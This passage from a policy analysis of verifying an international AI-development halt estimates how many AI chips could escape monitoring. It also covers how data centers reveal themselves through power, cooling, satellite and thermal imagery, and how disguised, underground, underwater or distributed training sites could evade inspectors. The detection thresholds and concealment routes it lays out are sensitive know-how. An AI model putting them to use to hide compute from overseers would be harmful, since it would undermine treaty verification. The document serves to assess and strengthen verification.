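A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's stricter draft agreement, but stresses that nobody knows. The table compares these forecasts with the estimates above. The first three are relative to today's 20.2 million, and the last is relative to the scenario's 200 million.

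| Source | What the figure covers | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.4% to 8% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips without a traceable owner | about 1 million | 5% |
| MIRI researcher | Chips that escape monitoring under MIRI's draft | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% |
| AI Futures Project | Chips that China could divert, starting a year early | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |

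The MIRI researcher's guess and the AI Futures Project's estimate are quite similar as shares of the world's chips. They differ in absolute numbers mostly because they assume different numbers of chips exist when the halt begins. The MIRI researcher's percentages would give a range of 100,000 to 5 million if applied to 200 million H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft is meant to take effect soon, before companies have built most of those chips, and this timing may be a bigger advantage than anything in its inspection rules.

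The two forecasts also make different assumptions about what governments would do. The AI Futures Project models a capable state making a deliberate effort to cheat. The MIRI researcher imagines leaders who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. Such leaders would find more hidden chips, because they would accept intrusive inspections and spend billions more if the first ones failed.

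Neither forecast is based on much data. The smuggling record is the nearest precedent, and its median of 3% is above the top of both ranges. The forecasts can be right only if inspectors do considerably better than American export enforcement has done. That seems achievable with full sales records and access to both countries' data centers, but no government has tried to locate nearly all of the world's AI chips.

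By these estimates, a large state could probably hide tens of thousands of H100-equivalents from an agreement, and perhaps several hundred thousand if it prepared well and the world's stock had grown. A small private group would be unlikely to get more than a few hundred. It could buy that many on the black market under today's rules, but after a halt it would compete with states for a shrinking supply of unregistered chips. A few hundred chips would still be enough to violate a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. A later section covers what larger hidden stocks could achieve, which also depends on training methods.

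### Diverting early, and wearing out

A state that plans to cheat has good reason to start before it signs an agreement. Until the agreement takes effect, moving chips to a secret site breaks no treaty, and no foreign inspectors are present to notice. States would also have plenty of warning, because negotiations between great powers are slow and hard to keep secret. On a smaller scale, Huawei stockpiled memory with a few months' notice. For this reason, the AI Futures Project includes a year of preparation in its estimate, and a state that began earlier might hide more chips.

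Governments can reduce this advantage by tracking chips before they negotiate an agreement. If they adopted CNAS's notification rule now to catch smugglers, inspectors would later have a list of which chips went where. Older sales records would also help, because a company that bought 10,000 chips in 2025 can't erase the purchase from Nvidia's accounts. The records would show that chips were missing, but not where they were. A cheating state would probably claim that the missing chips had broken or that their owner had sold them abroad, and inspectors would have to decide whether to believe it.

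Once inspectors monitor new production, a hidden stock of chips would shrink, because chips fail with use and the project would have trouble replacing them. There seems to be no good public estimate of how fast this happens, and the MIRI researcher who raises the point knows of none. If 10% of a project's chips failed each year, 100,000 chips would fall to about 59,000 after five years and 35,000 after ten. At 5% a year, about 60,000 would still work after ten years. A project could slow the decline by leaving some chips switched off as spares, but it would then have fewer to use at the start.

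Algorithmic progress offsets chip failures by making the remaining chips more useful. At the historical rate of progress, a stock that lost 10% of its chips each year would still become about 2.7 times as useful annually. If a halt cut progress to a tenth of that speed, the same failure rate would almost exactly cancel it, and the project would be about as capable after ten years as when it began.

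## What a large data center gives away: buildings, heat and electricity

Once a covert project has its chips, it must house, power and cool them. PauseAI relies on these needs when it replies that large training sites would be hard to hide. This claim is easiest to judge for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Disguise and burial, which the next section covers, can only make detection harder.

### Power and heat

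A computer chip does no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. According to O'Reilly's *Cooling Your Data Center*, all the power a data center consumes becomes heat except for a few watts that leave through its data lines. A data center that draws 10 megawatts therefore gives off almost 10 megawatts of heat. Operators have to remove the heat as fast as the chips produce it, because hot equipment wears out sooner and can catch fire. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, reports that most operators keep their server rooms between 18 and 27°C.

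A single H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's standard server, which combines eight of them with other processors, memory and networking, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 100 chips need 0.13 MW, 10,000 need 13 MW and 100,000 need about 130 MW. Cooling and power conversion add to this. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps large AI data centers, assumes an extra 20% at peak for the biggest cloud companies and 40% for others. With an extra 20%, a site with 100,000 H100s would draw around 150 MW.

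These estimates fit the figures for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, one of two sites examined in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Colossus has 200,000 AI chips and an expected power supply of 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten round down to one kilowatt, so they treat 10,000 chips as a 10 MW site.

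Pilz and Heim equate 1 MW with the electricity use of about 1,000 American households. By that measure, 100 H100s use as much electricity as 130 homes, which is hardly noticeable in a town. A site with 10,000 H100s uses slightly more than a large electric train, and one with 100,000 uses as much as a city of more than 100,000 people.

The power needed for a given amount of computing falls as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that the Nebraska site ran 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. A 10 MW building with the same mix of chips could hold around 23,000 H100-equivalents in 2028.

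Estimates of the smallest detectable site will therefore go out of date faster if they are stated in H100-equivalents than if they are stated in megawatts. A halt that kept new chips from a covert project would slow this trend, because the project would have only the chips it had diverted.

### What shows from above

Building a large data center takes months or years, and most of the work happens outdoors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, and was planned to take two years to build. Even xAI's first Colossus cluster, which was built unusually quickly, reportedly took 122 days. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings.

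The Federation of American Scientists used such images, along with sharper ones, to follow the construction of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame still seemed incomplete in August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show how many rows of computers a building will hold.

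Once a data center is built, the best clue is usually its cooling equipment. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes up about half a square meter of floor and uses over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers. Fans and ordinary air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the server rooms. Cooling towers then evaporate some of the water, or air-cooled chillers blow air over refrigerant coils. The towers or chillers usually stand outside the building or on its roof, with rows of fans on top. Epoch AI looks for them along with a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size would have trucks and loading areas around it instead.

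Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. In other cases the estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of a reference figure, although Epoch AI had partly tuned its method on those same figures. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

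Some large sites have no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, but it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as server racks get denser. For now, it is a serious exception to the claim that large AI sites are easy to recognize from above.

Thermal infrared cameras measure the temperature of surfaces, so they can help show whether a data center is running. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square meters. It would release around 5 kilowatts of heat per square meter, about five times the strength of bright midday sunlight. Most of this heat leaves in warm air or water vapor, which a thermal camera detects mainly by the surfaces they warm.

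The company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters in March 2026. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that a SatVu image at that resolution showed where heat escaped from a 700 MW site. Drones can get much closer. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a flight over a 50 MW data center building in Vineland that was supposed to start up in October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. Under a halt, inspectors could use the same method to check that a declared site was switched off. Infrared is less useful for finding unknown sites, because many factories are warm too.

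Coarser temperature measurements can't single out a building. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) used satellite records to study how data centers warm their surroundings. It found that land around more than 6,000 data centers warmed by about 2°C on average from 2004 to 2024, and by 9°C in some places, according to Fortune (2026). This is good evidence that the heat spreads well beyond the buildings, but the 2°C figure is an average across thousands of known sites, and an area can warm by that much for many other reasons.

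Satellites can photograph a country without its consent. Drones and aircraft produce much more detailed pictures and can view a building from the side, but they need access to the country's airspace, which the state can refuse. States are also the most likely owners of large secret sites.

### Power lines and electricity records

A data center's connection to the grid is also often visible. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image of Colossus that marked an existing 8 MW substation and the planned site of a 150 MW one. A later image showed a third substation about as large as the second. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it would supply roughly another 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's announcement of a 300 MW total.

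On-site power plants are visible too. In 2024 xAI obtained permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. Outsiders had found a violation that official paperwork didn't show, though they already knew which site to look at.

Electricity records would show how consumption changes over the day, which photographs can't. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a training cluster uses a fairly steady amount day and night. So do several other kinds of business. For sites using 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275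 MW. At 1 MW, similar customers include large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration.

To see these records, inspectors need the utility's cooperation, which they may not get in a country that is cheating. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records. The records are most useful when combined with satellite images. A plain building that draws 10 MW for no visible reason would deserve a visit, even though neither the image nor the electricity use looks suspicious by itself.

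### The size at which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site can get before each of these methods stops working. They analyzed sites of different sizes, mostly by comparing each site's cooling equipment and power use with those of ordinary buildings. The table combines their findings with the power figures above and with Pilz and Heim's counts of the world's data centers.

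| H100-equivalents | Power for the servers | Typical outdoor cooling | Data centers worldwide of about this power or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large groups of towers or chillers | 110 to 225 |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

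They conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. The argument depends on such a site having more cooling equipment than is normal for a building its size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a 2,000-square-meter building with an array of towers would look very odd.

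A site with 1,000 chips looks mostly ordinary. It needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, supermarkets and medium-sized offices also use. A shipping container with 100 chips needs only cooling units like the air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Its power use is unremarkable too, since millions of commercial customers in the United States could plausibly use 100 kilowatts.

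The direct evidence for the 10 MW boundary comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites is a very small sample. A program that could recognize half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true boundary could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Their argument about cooling equipment supports a boundary in this range but doesn't give a precise figure.

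The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about large sites. It considers ordinary satellite images good for following a known data center but poor for finding an unknown one, because even very large ones can look too generic. Part of the disagreement is probably about the task, since Clymer's result is better evidence about recognizing a data center in a picture than about searching a whole country for one. Searching is harder because it means examining a huge number of buildings without raising too many false alarms.

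Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reveal even a site with 5,000 H100s. They estimate that it would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state could hide such a site if it had the chips. They also point out that a state could link several of these sites for one training run.

These limits matter more for some proposed halts than for others. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A site near the boundary could therefore reach about 85 times the MIRI draft's limit in that period, but it would need more than three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP that the loosest proposals forbid.

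### How many buildings inspectors would have to check

Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023. They estimated the number above 100 MW by adding up the sites that big technology companies had reported, and checked the total against the industry's electricity use. They also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and compared this range with commercial directories, which mostly list data centers that rent out space. One directory listed about 2,200 of these and another more than 8,500. Such sites make up perhaps 40% of all data centers, so the directories imply totals of about 5,500 and 21,250.

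These figures are probably too low. Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many smaller company-owned sites and many in China, and companies have built many more data centers since 2023. The figures also cover only facilities that people already call data centers, and a covert cluster could be in a building that appears in no directory.

If 20 teams of inspectors each visited one site a week, they would need 4 to 15 months to visit all the data centers above 10 MW, but 10 to 29 years to visit all those above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could shorten both lists by starting with sites that nobody had declared or that looked suspicious for some other reason.

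Most of these data centers have little to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that work other than AI accounted for more than 80% of data centers' power use. Inspectors who visited every site would spend much of their time in buildings without AI chips, and some governments would refuse them entry to data centers that run classified networks. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend concentrating on the chips and treating the search for buildings as a supplement. That seems right for new chips, but if inspectors haven't tracked a chip from the factory, they may still have to find the building it is in.

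### What the public catalog misses

Epoch AI's public catalog of large AI data centers gives some idea of what people without government powers can find. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 46%, with a 90% confidence range from 30% to 79%.

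Much of the gap reflects what Epoch AI has chosen to look for. Its researchers begin with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases, then consult permits and satellite images. Most of the sites they list are in the United States. They prioritize the largest and, with some exceptions, leave out any that opened before 2024. The catalog is missing many data centers below 100 MW, which together could hold a large share of the world's AI chips. A chip that isn't in the catalog is therefore much more likely to be in an ordinary commercial building than in a secret one.

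For the same reason, the rise from 15% to 46% is weak evidence that anyone could find a covert project. Epoch AI located Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, after the New York Times reported on them. Analysts looked for newly cleared land in the county and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A covert project would try to avoid such publicity, and its buildings might not resemble any company's standard design.

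Intelligence agencies have better resources than a research group that relies mainly on public information. A recent high-resolution image can cost a private researcher several thousand dollars, while a government with its own satellites can photograph the same area repeatedly. Agencies can also intercept communications and recruit informants. A treaty could give inspectors access to chip sales records, and perhaps to the records of companies that sell other specialized data center equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest using these equipment records as another way to find hidden sites.

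A lead from any of these sources could narrow the search from a whole country to a few buildings, and satellite images are much more useful at that stage. If inspectors began to suspect a building several years into a halt, they could also check older images from its construction to see how much cooling and electrical equipment the builders had installed.

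## Data centers built to be hidden: disguised, underground and underwater sites

An ordinary data center has visible cooling towers and power lines because its owner has no reason to hide them. A state with a covert project could pay to hide its data center inside a factory, under a mountain or on the seabed. Baker and colleagues expect such sites to be hard to detect with satellite images and inspections.

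A hidden data center still needs people to dig its tunnel or build its underwater capsules, deliver chips and transformers, and replace whatever breaks. Hiding a site therefore shifts the evidence from its operation to its construction, supply and maintenance, which inspectors can see only if they are watching at the right time. If a state finishes building before a halt begins, inspectors may have only old satellite images and purchase records to work from.

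### Training a frontier model on the seabed

Underwater sites are the only kind that researchers have studied in much detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could complete a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, and whether anyone would notice.

Existing underwater data centers are tiny by comparison. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers, without AI chips, on 240 kilowatts off the Scottish islands of Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander, the only commercial operator that Teague and colleagues found, has modules of about 400 servers off Hainan. Its newer site near Shanghai was using 2.3 MW in May 2026, but is only partly submerged. Larger projects are still only planned. ChinaTechNews' *Underwater data center proposed for Alaska's Cook Inlet by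 East Coast company* (2026) describes a 100 MW project with 66 server "hives" and as many as 350 tidal turbines. The developer has so far sought only permits to do studies.

Power and cooling would not be the main problem. The site would draw about 150 MW, or perhaps 200 MW with newer hardware, and submarine cables already carry around a gigawatt. Seawater is also an excellent coolant. Natick used 3% of its power for cooling, while air-cooled data centers on land have historically used 25 to 40%. The project would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, which is more power per capsule than anyone has independently verified under water.

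Maintenance is much harder underwater. Technicians at a training cluster regularly reseat network connectors, clean optical fibers and swap failed links. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians can't open a sealed capsule on the seabed, so the operator would have to raise the whole capsule to make a repair.

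Servers seem to last longer under water. Those in Microsoft's Natick capsule failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, perhaps because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to knock cables loose. But Teague and colleagues don't expect the nitrogen to help with optical connections, which are probably the least reliable part of a large cluster.

The Llama 3 figures may still exaggerate the problem, because software can often restart a run on spare machines without any repair. Even if every interruption had permanently disabled a server with eight chips, Meta would have lost only about 20% of its chips in 54 days. A project with plenty of spares might therefore finish a short run. After two years at that rate, only about 5% of the chips would still work. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could get around the maintenance problem with spare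 capacity and extra network links, but that this would take so much time and money that it would make sense only if concealment were the main goal.

An underwater site would also be vulnerable to sabotage. The 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed that saboteurs can attack major undersea infrastructure and be hard to identify afterwards. The owner of a secret data center couldn't publicly protest an attack without admitting that the site existed.

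### How others might find an underwater site

Heat usually wouldn't reveal the site. It would release up to 200 MW into the water, but in most coastal conditions the sea would spread this heat until the change in surface temperature was smaller than natural variation. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW. SatVu's new thermal satellite wouldn't make detection much easier, because it lacks the infrared channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

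Underwater microphones could detect the site only at short range. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues very roughly estimate the detection range at 5 to 20 kilometers. A country's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from its coast, so a rival would probably have to place microphones inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so detecting the hum would reveal very little about its source. Inspectors could confirm what was there with a sonar-equipped underwater vehicle, but only if the treaty permitted such surveys. A state that refused them would at least attract suspicion.

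Satellite images are the best way to find an underwater data center, provided that analysts look at the shipyards and ships used to build it. Optical and radar satellites can't see the site once it is running. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and their submarine yards are the most likely places to make large pressure-resistant capsules. Around 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that stop. Governments already use this method to enforce sanctions.

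Analysts could miss the construction if it finished before the halt began or looked like ordinary commercial work. They would have more chances to detect the site later, because frequent repairs would keep bringing ships back to it. Teague and colleagues conclude that intelligence agencies should monitor this possibility, but that hiding a data center on land would be much easier for a state.

### Disguised industrial buildings

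A data center inside an ordinary industrial building needs no special ships, and technicians can reach a failed part in minutes. Deliveries and staff movements look much like those of a factory. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a disguised building to be the easiest option for a covert project, although once it was running, inspectors might detect it more easily than an underwater site.

The building would still need an explanation for its electricity use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculated how many American industrial sites could hide a large cluster's electricity use. A project would need about 20,000 H100s to complete 10^27 FLOP in two years, and with cooling they would draw about 32 MW. Parshall assumes that the extra load would be noticeable if it exceeded a fifth of the host's own use, so the host would have to use at least 150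 MW on average. Only about fifty sites qualify, excluding data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which inspectors would already be monitoring. All are in heavily documented industries, such as oil refining, steel and semiconductors.

Twenty teams of inspectors visiting one site a week could check all fifty in three weeks. That is very encouraging for a country policing its own companies, the case Parshall had in mind, but much less so for one inspecting a rival state. Parshall's method needs trustworthy data from the grid, and a government that ran the covert project might falsify them. China also has far more heavy industry than the United States, so its list would be longer, and a smaller cluster could be hidden behind many more hosts.

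Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War shows that a state can disguise a large industrial project. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya had no security fence and no visible electricity supply. Inspectors learned only later that an underground cable connected the plant to a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. The Pentagon admitted that allied forces never attacked another nuclear site, Furat, because they took it for a general industrial plant (Los Angeles Times, *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says*, 1991). The size of the whole program surprised the UN inspectors who uncovered it after the war. Davis and Kay estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion.

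Tarmiya was not yet giving off the heat of a full plant, because Iraq had started only eight of the 90 uranium separators it was designed for. A covert AI project would have to run most of its chips at full power for months, and inspectors under a halt would also have sales records for AI chips. But Iraq was much poorer than the United States or China, and it still hid a program with tens of thousands of employees.

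### Underground sites

Large underground data centers already exist. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway opened in 2017 in a former mine. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* reports that it has 75 underground halls and could reach 200 MW, enough for more than 100,000 H100s. In March 2026 the investment firm 3i Infrastructure agreed to invest €300 million in it (Oladimeji, 2026, *3i Infrastructure Buys Majority Stake in Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter*). Lefdal advertises for customers, so its success isn't evidence that anyone could keep such a site secret.

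Burying a data center doesn't get rid of its heat. Rock conducts heat slowly, so nearly all the heat has to leave in air or water, through openings that inspectors might find. Digging can be conspicuous too. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 20,000 square meters. If the halls were five meters high, workers would have to remove about 100,000 cubic meters of solid rock, or very roughly 10,000 truckloads once it was broken up. That would look odd in an empty valley but not at a mine, and using existing tunnels would require much less digging.

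Military analysts have worked on this problem for decades. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the available methods in *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999). The group judged that an underground site could be detected from above, but that its purpose would be very difficult to determine once it was complete. Power-line sensors had to be within about 100 meters of a site and ground vibration sensors within about a kilometer, so they can help identify a suspected site but are no use for searching a country. Like most earlier studies, the review concluded that there are "no silver bullets" and that analysts have to combine many sources, including human informants.

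There are many candidate sites. The National Academies' 2005 report *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets* cites a US intelligence count of about 10,000 hardened or buried facilities in the territory of potential adversaries, a fifth of them with a major strategic function. The number of known strategic facilities was growing by about 10% a year, mostly because US intelligence kept discovering existing ones and partly because countries were building more. Agencies did find hidden sites, but some had presumably existed for years before they were found. These figures are old, and satellites have improved a great deal since, but better pictures of a tunnel entrance don't show what is inside.

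### Power without the grid

Disguised and underground sites would be harder to find if they didn't depend on the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that naval reactors reach the low hundreds of megawatts, roughly what a site with 100,000 H100s needs, so a state might use one to power such a site covertly. Few countries build naval reactors, but the United States and China do. One reactor might not be enough, because reactors are often rated by their heat output, and only about a third of that heat becomes electricity.

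Generating power on site creates other traces. A reactor or fuel-burning generator also gives off waste heat, so a site that supplied 130 MW to its chips might release 300 to 400 MW of heat in total. Diesel generators use roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a site with 10,000 H100s would need two or three tanker trucks of fuel a day, and one with 100,000 would need about 26. A gas plant for the larger site would need a pipeline. Solar panels for even the smaller site would cover more than a square kilometer.

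An existing factory with its own power station would avoid some of these problems, and about half of Parshall's fifty sites rely on their own generation. Such a site would have to cut production or sell less electricity to free up 32 MW without burning more fuel. In the United States, grid operators meter those sales and plants report their generation monthly, so the change would probably appear in the records. Parshall leaves fully off-grid power for future work.

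Commercial developers are designing off-grid data centers for legitimate reasons, mainly to avoid local opposition and delays in connecting to the grid. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes a plan for up to 1,000 MW of computing underground without grid electricity or municipal water, with the first deals expected in 2027. Several other companies want to power AI servers at sea with waves or tides. One of them, Mocean Energy, has tested a unit that generated about 10 kilowatts, barely enough for one server with eight H100s (*The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters*, TechSpot, 2026). These designs are too immature to help a covert project now. If they succeed, inspectors will no longer be able to treat an off-grid data center as suspicious in itself.

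### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can confidently rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be hard to hide. They describe active concealment as under-investigated and give no probability. No published study of disguised or underground data centers seems to be as thorough as the one on underwater sites, and there seems to be no public test in which one team hid a data center and another searched for it. The historical record is also biased because it includes only the secret sites that somebody eventually found.

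More efficient chips are also making the upper half of this range easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that a single 42 MW building in Norway holds about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

Inspectors therefore could not rely on satellite images to find large sites, and PauseAI's argument that such sites are hard to hide is too strong if it means that they could. A halt that depended on spotting unusual buildings could miss a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach even the loosest proposed limit in about four months. The other methods that Baker and colleagues recommend, such as chip tracking and whistleblower programs, work equally well whether the site is in a warehouse or under a mountain.

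But a hidden site may be unlikely to exist even if inspectors can't rule it out. Its owner would have to obtain the chips without leaving a gap in the sales records that would prompt a search, and would need builders and technicians who kept quiet. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to stay hidden for at least three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and every delivery or repair during that time could give inspectors a reason to visit.

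## Splitting training across many small sites

A covert project could also use distributed training to divide the work among many sites, each too small to stand out in a satellite image. Whether this would work depends mostly on how much data the sites have to exchange.

### Why training normally happens in one place

Developers train a model by repeating the same step hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the data. Each group calculates how to change every weight slightly so that its copy fits the data better. The groups then average their changes and apply the result to every copy, so all the copies are identical when the next step begins.

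Each exchange is large because it covers every weight. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, one full update is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put data-center links at hundreds of gigabits per second. The transfer takes 4 seconds at 400 Gbit/s and about 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, a fast connection for an office.

Over 200,000 steps, the transfers alone would take about nine days on the data-center link and ten years on the office connection. Real data centers are faster because they use many links at once and keep the chips computing while data moves. Home connections are much slower. Jaime Sevilla calculates in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

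### Exchanging updates less often

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a way to avoid most of these exchanges. Every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps. Each site then sends the difference between its new weights and the ones it started with. The sites average these differences, update the shared model and begin another round. In the original tests, training across eight groups of chips this way worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, one exchange every 500 steps would cut ten years of transfers to about a week.

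Later methods also make each exchange smaller. Sites can round their changes to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), sites exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training during each exchange. If the model is too big for any one site, each site can hold a few layers and pass intermediate results to the next. Sites must send these results at every training step, but Avraham and colleagues compress them about a hundredfold.

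Splitting training across sites still wastes computation, because copies of a model that train separately on different data improve in different ways, and averaging them loses some of the improvement. Epoch AI infers from published experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single site for the same result.

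A simulation by MIRI's Robi Rahman predicts a loss of that size at only 625 sites. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow, but the evidence comes from small models. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reports that researchers checked their predictions for DiLoCo on models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. Nobody has published a run with hundreds of separately trained copies of a large model, so any estimate of the penalty at that scale is a guess.

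Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scored answers, is easier to spread across sites. Much of the work is generating answers, and a site can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI reports that the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. A covert project that started from publicly available weights could therefore skip the part of training that is hardest to distribute.

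### The largest public runs

Several companies openly train models over the internet, mostly so that people without a data center can take part. The table lists four of their runs. A token is a word or part of a word, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token.

| Run | Year | Weights | Tokens | Computation | Share of MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 6% |
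| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3% |

Covenant-72B is the training run most relevant to a covert project because it used small clusters of AI chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, just above the size at which MIRI's draft requires registration. The sites alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates over connections of at most 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

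The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues note that the models' data and training recipes differ, so the scores don't isolate the effect of distributed training. The scores do show that a distributed run can produce a working model of this size. *ImportAI 449* says the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

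Pluralis-8B was a harder test of training on unreliable equipment. Its 330 contributors mostly used consumer graphics chips on internet connections, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. Avraham and colleagues report that the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. The model was small, though, and the run used about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computation.

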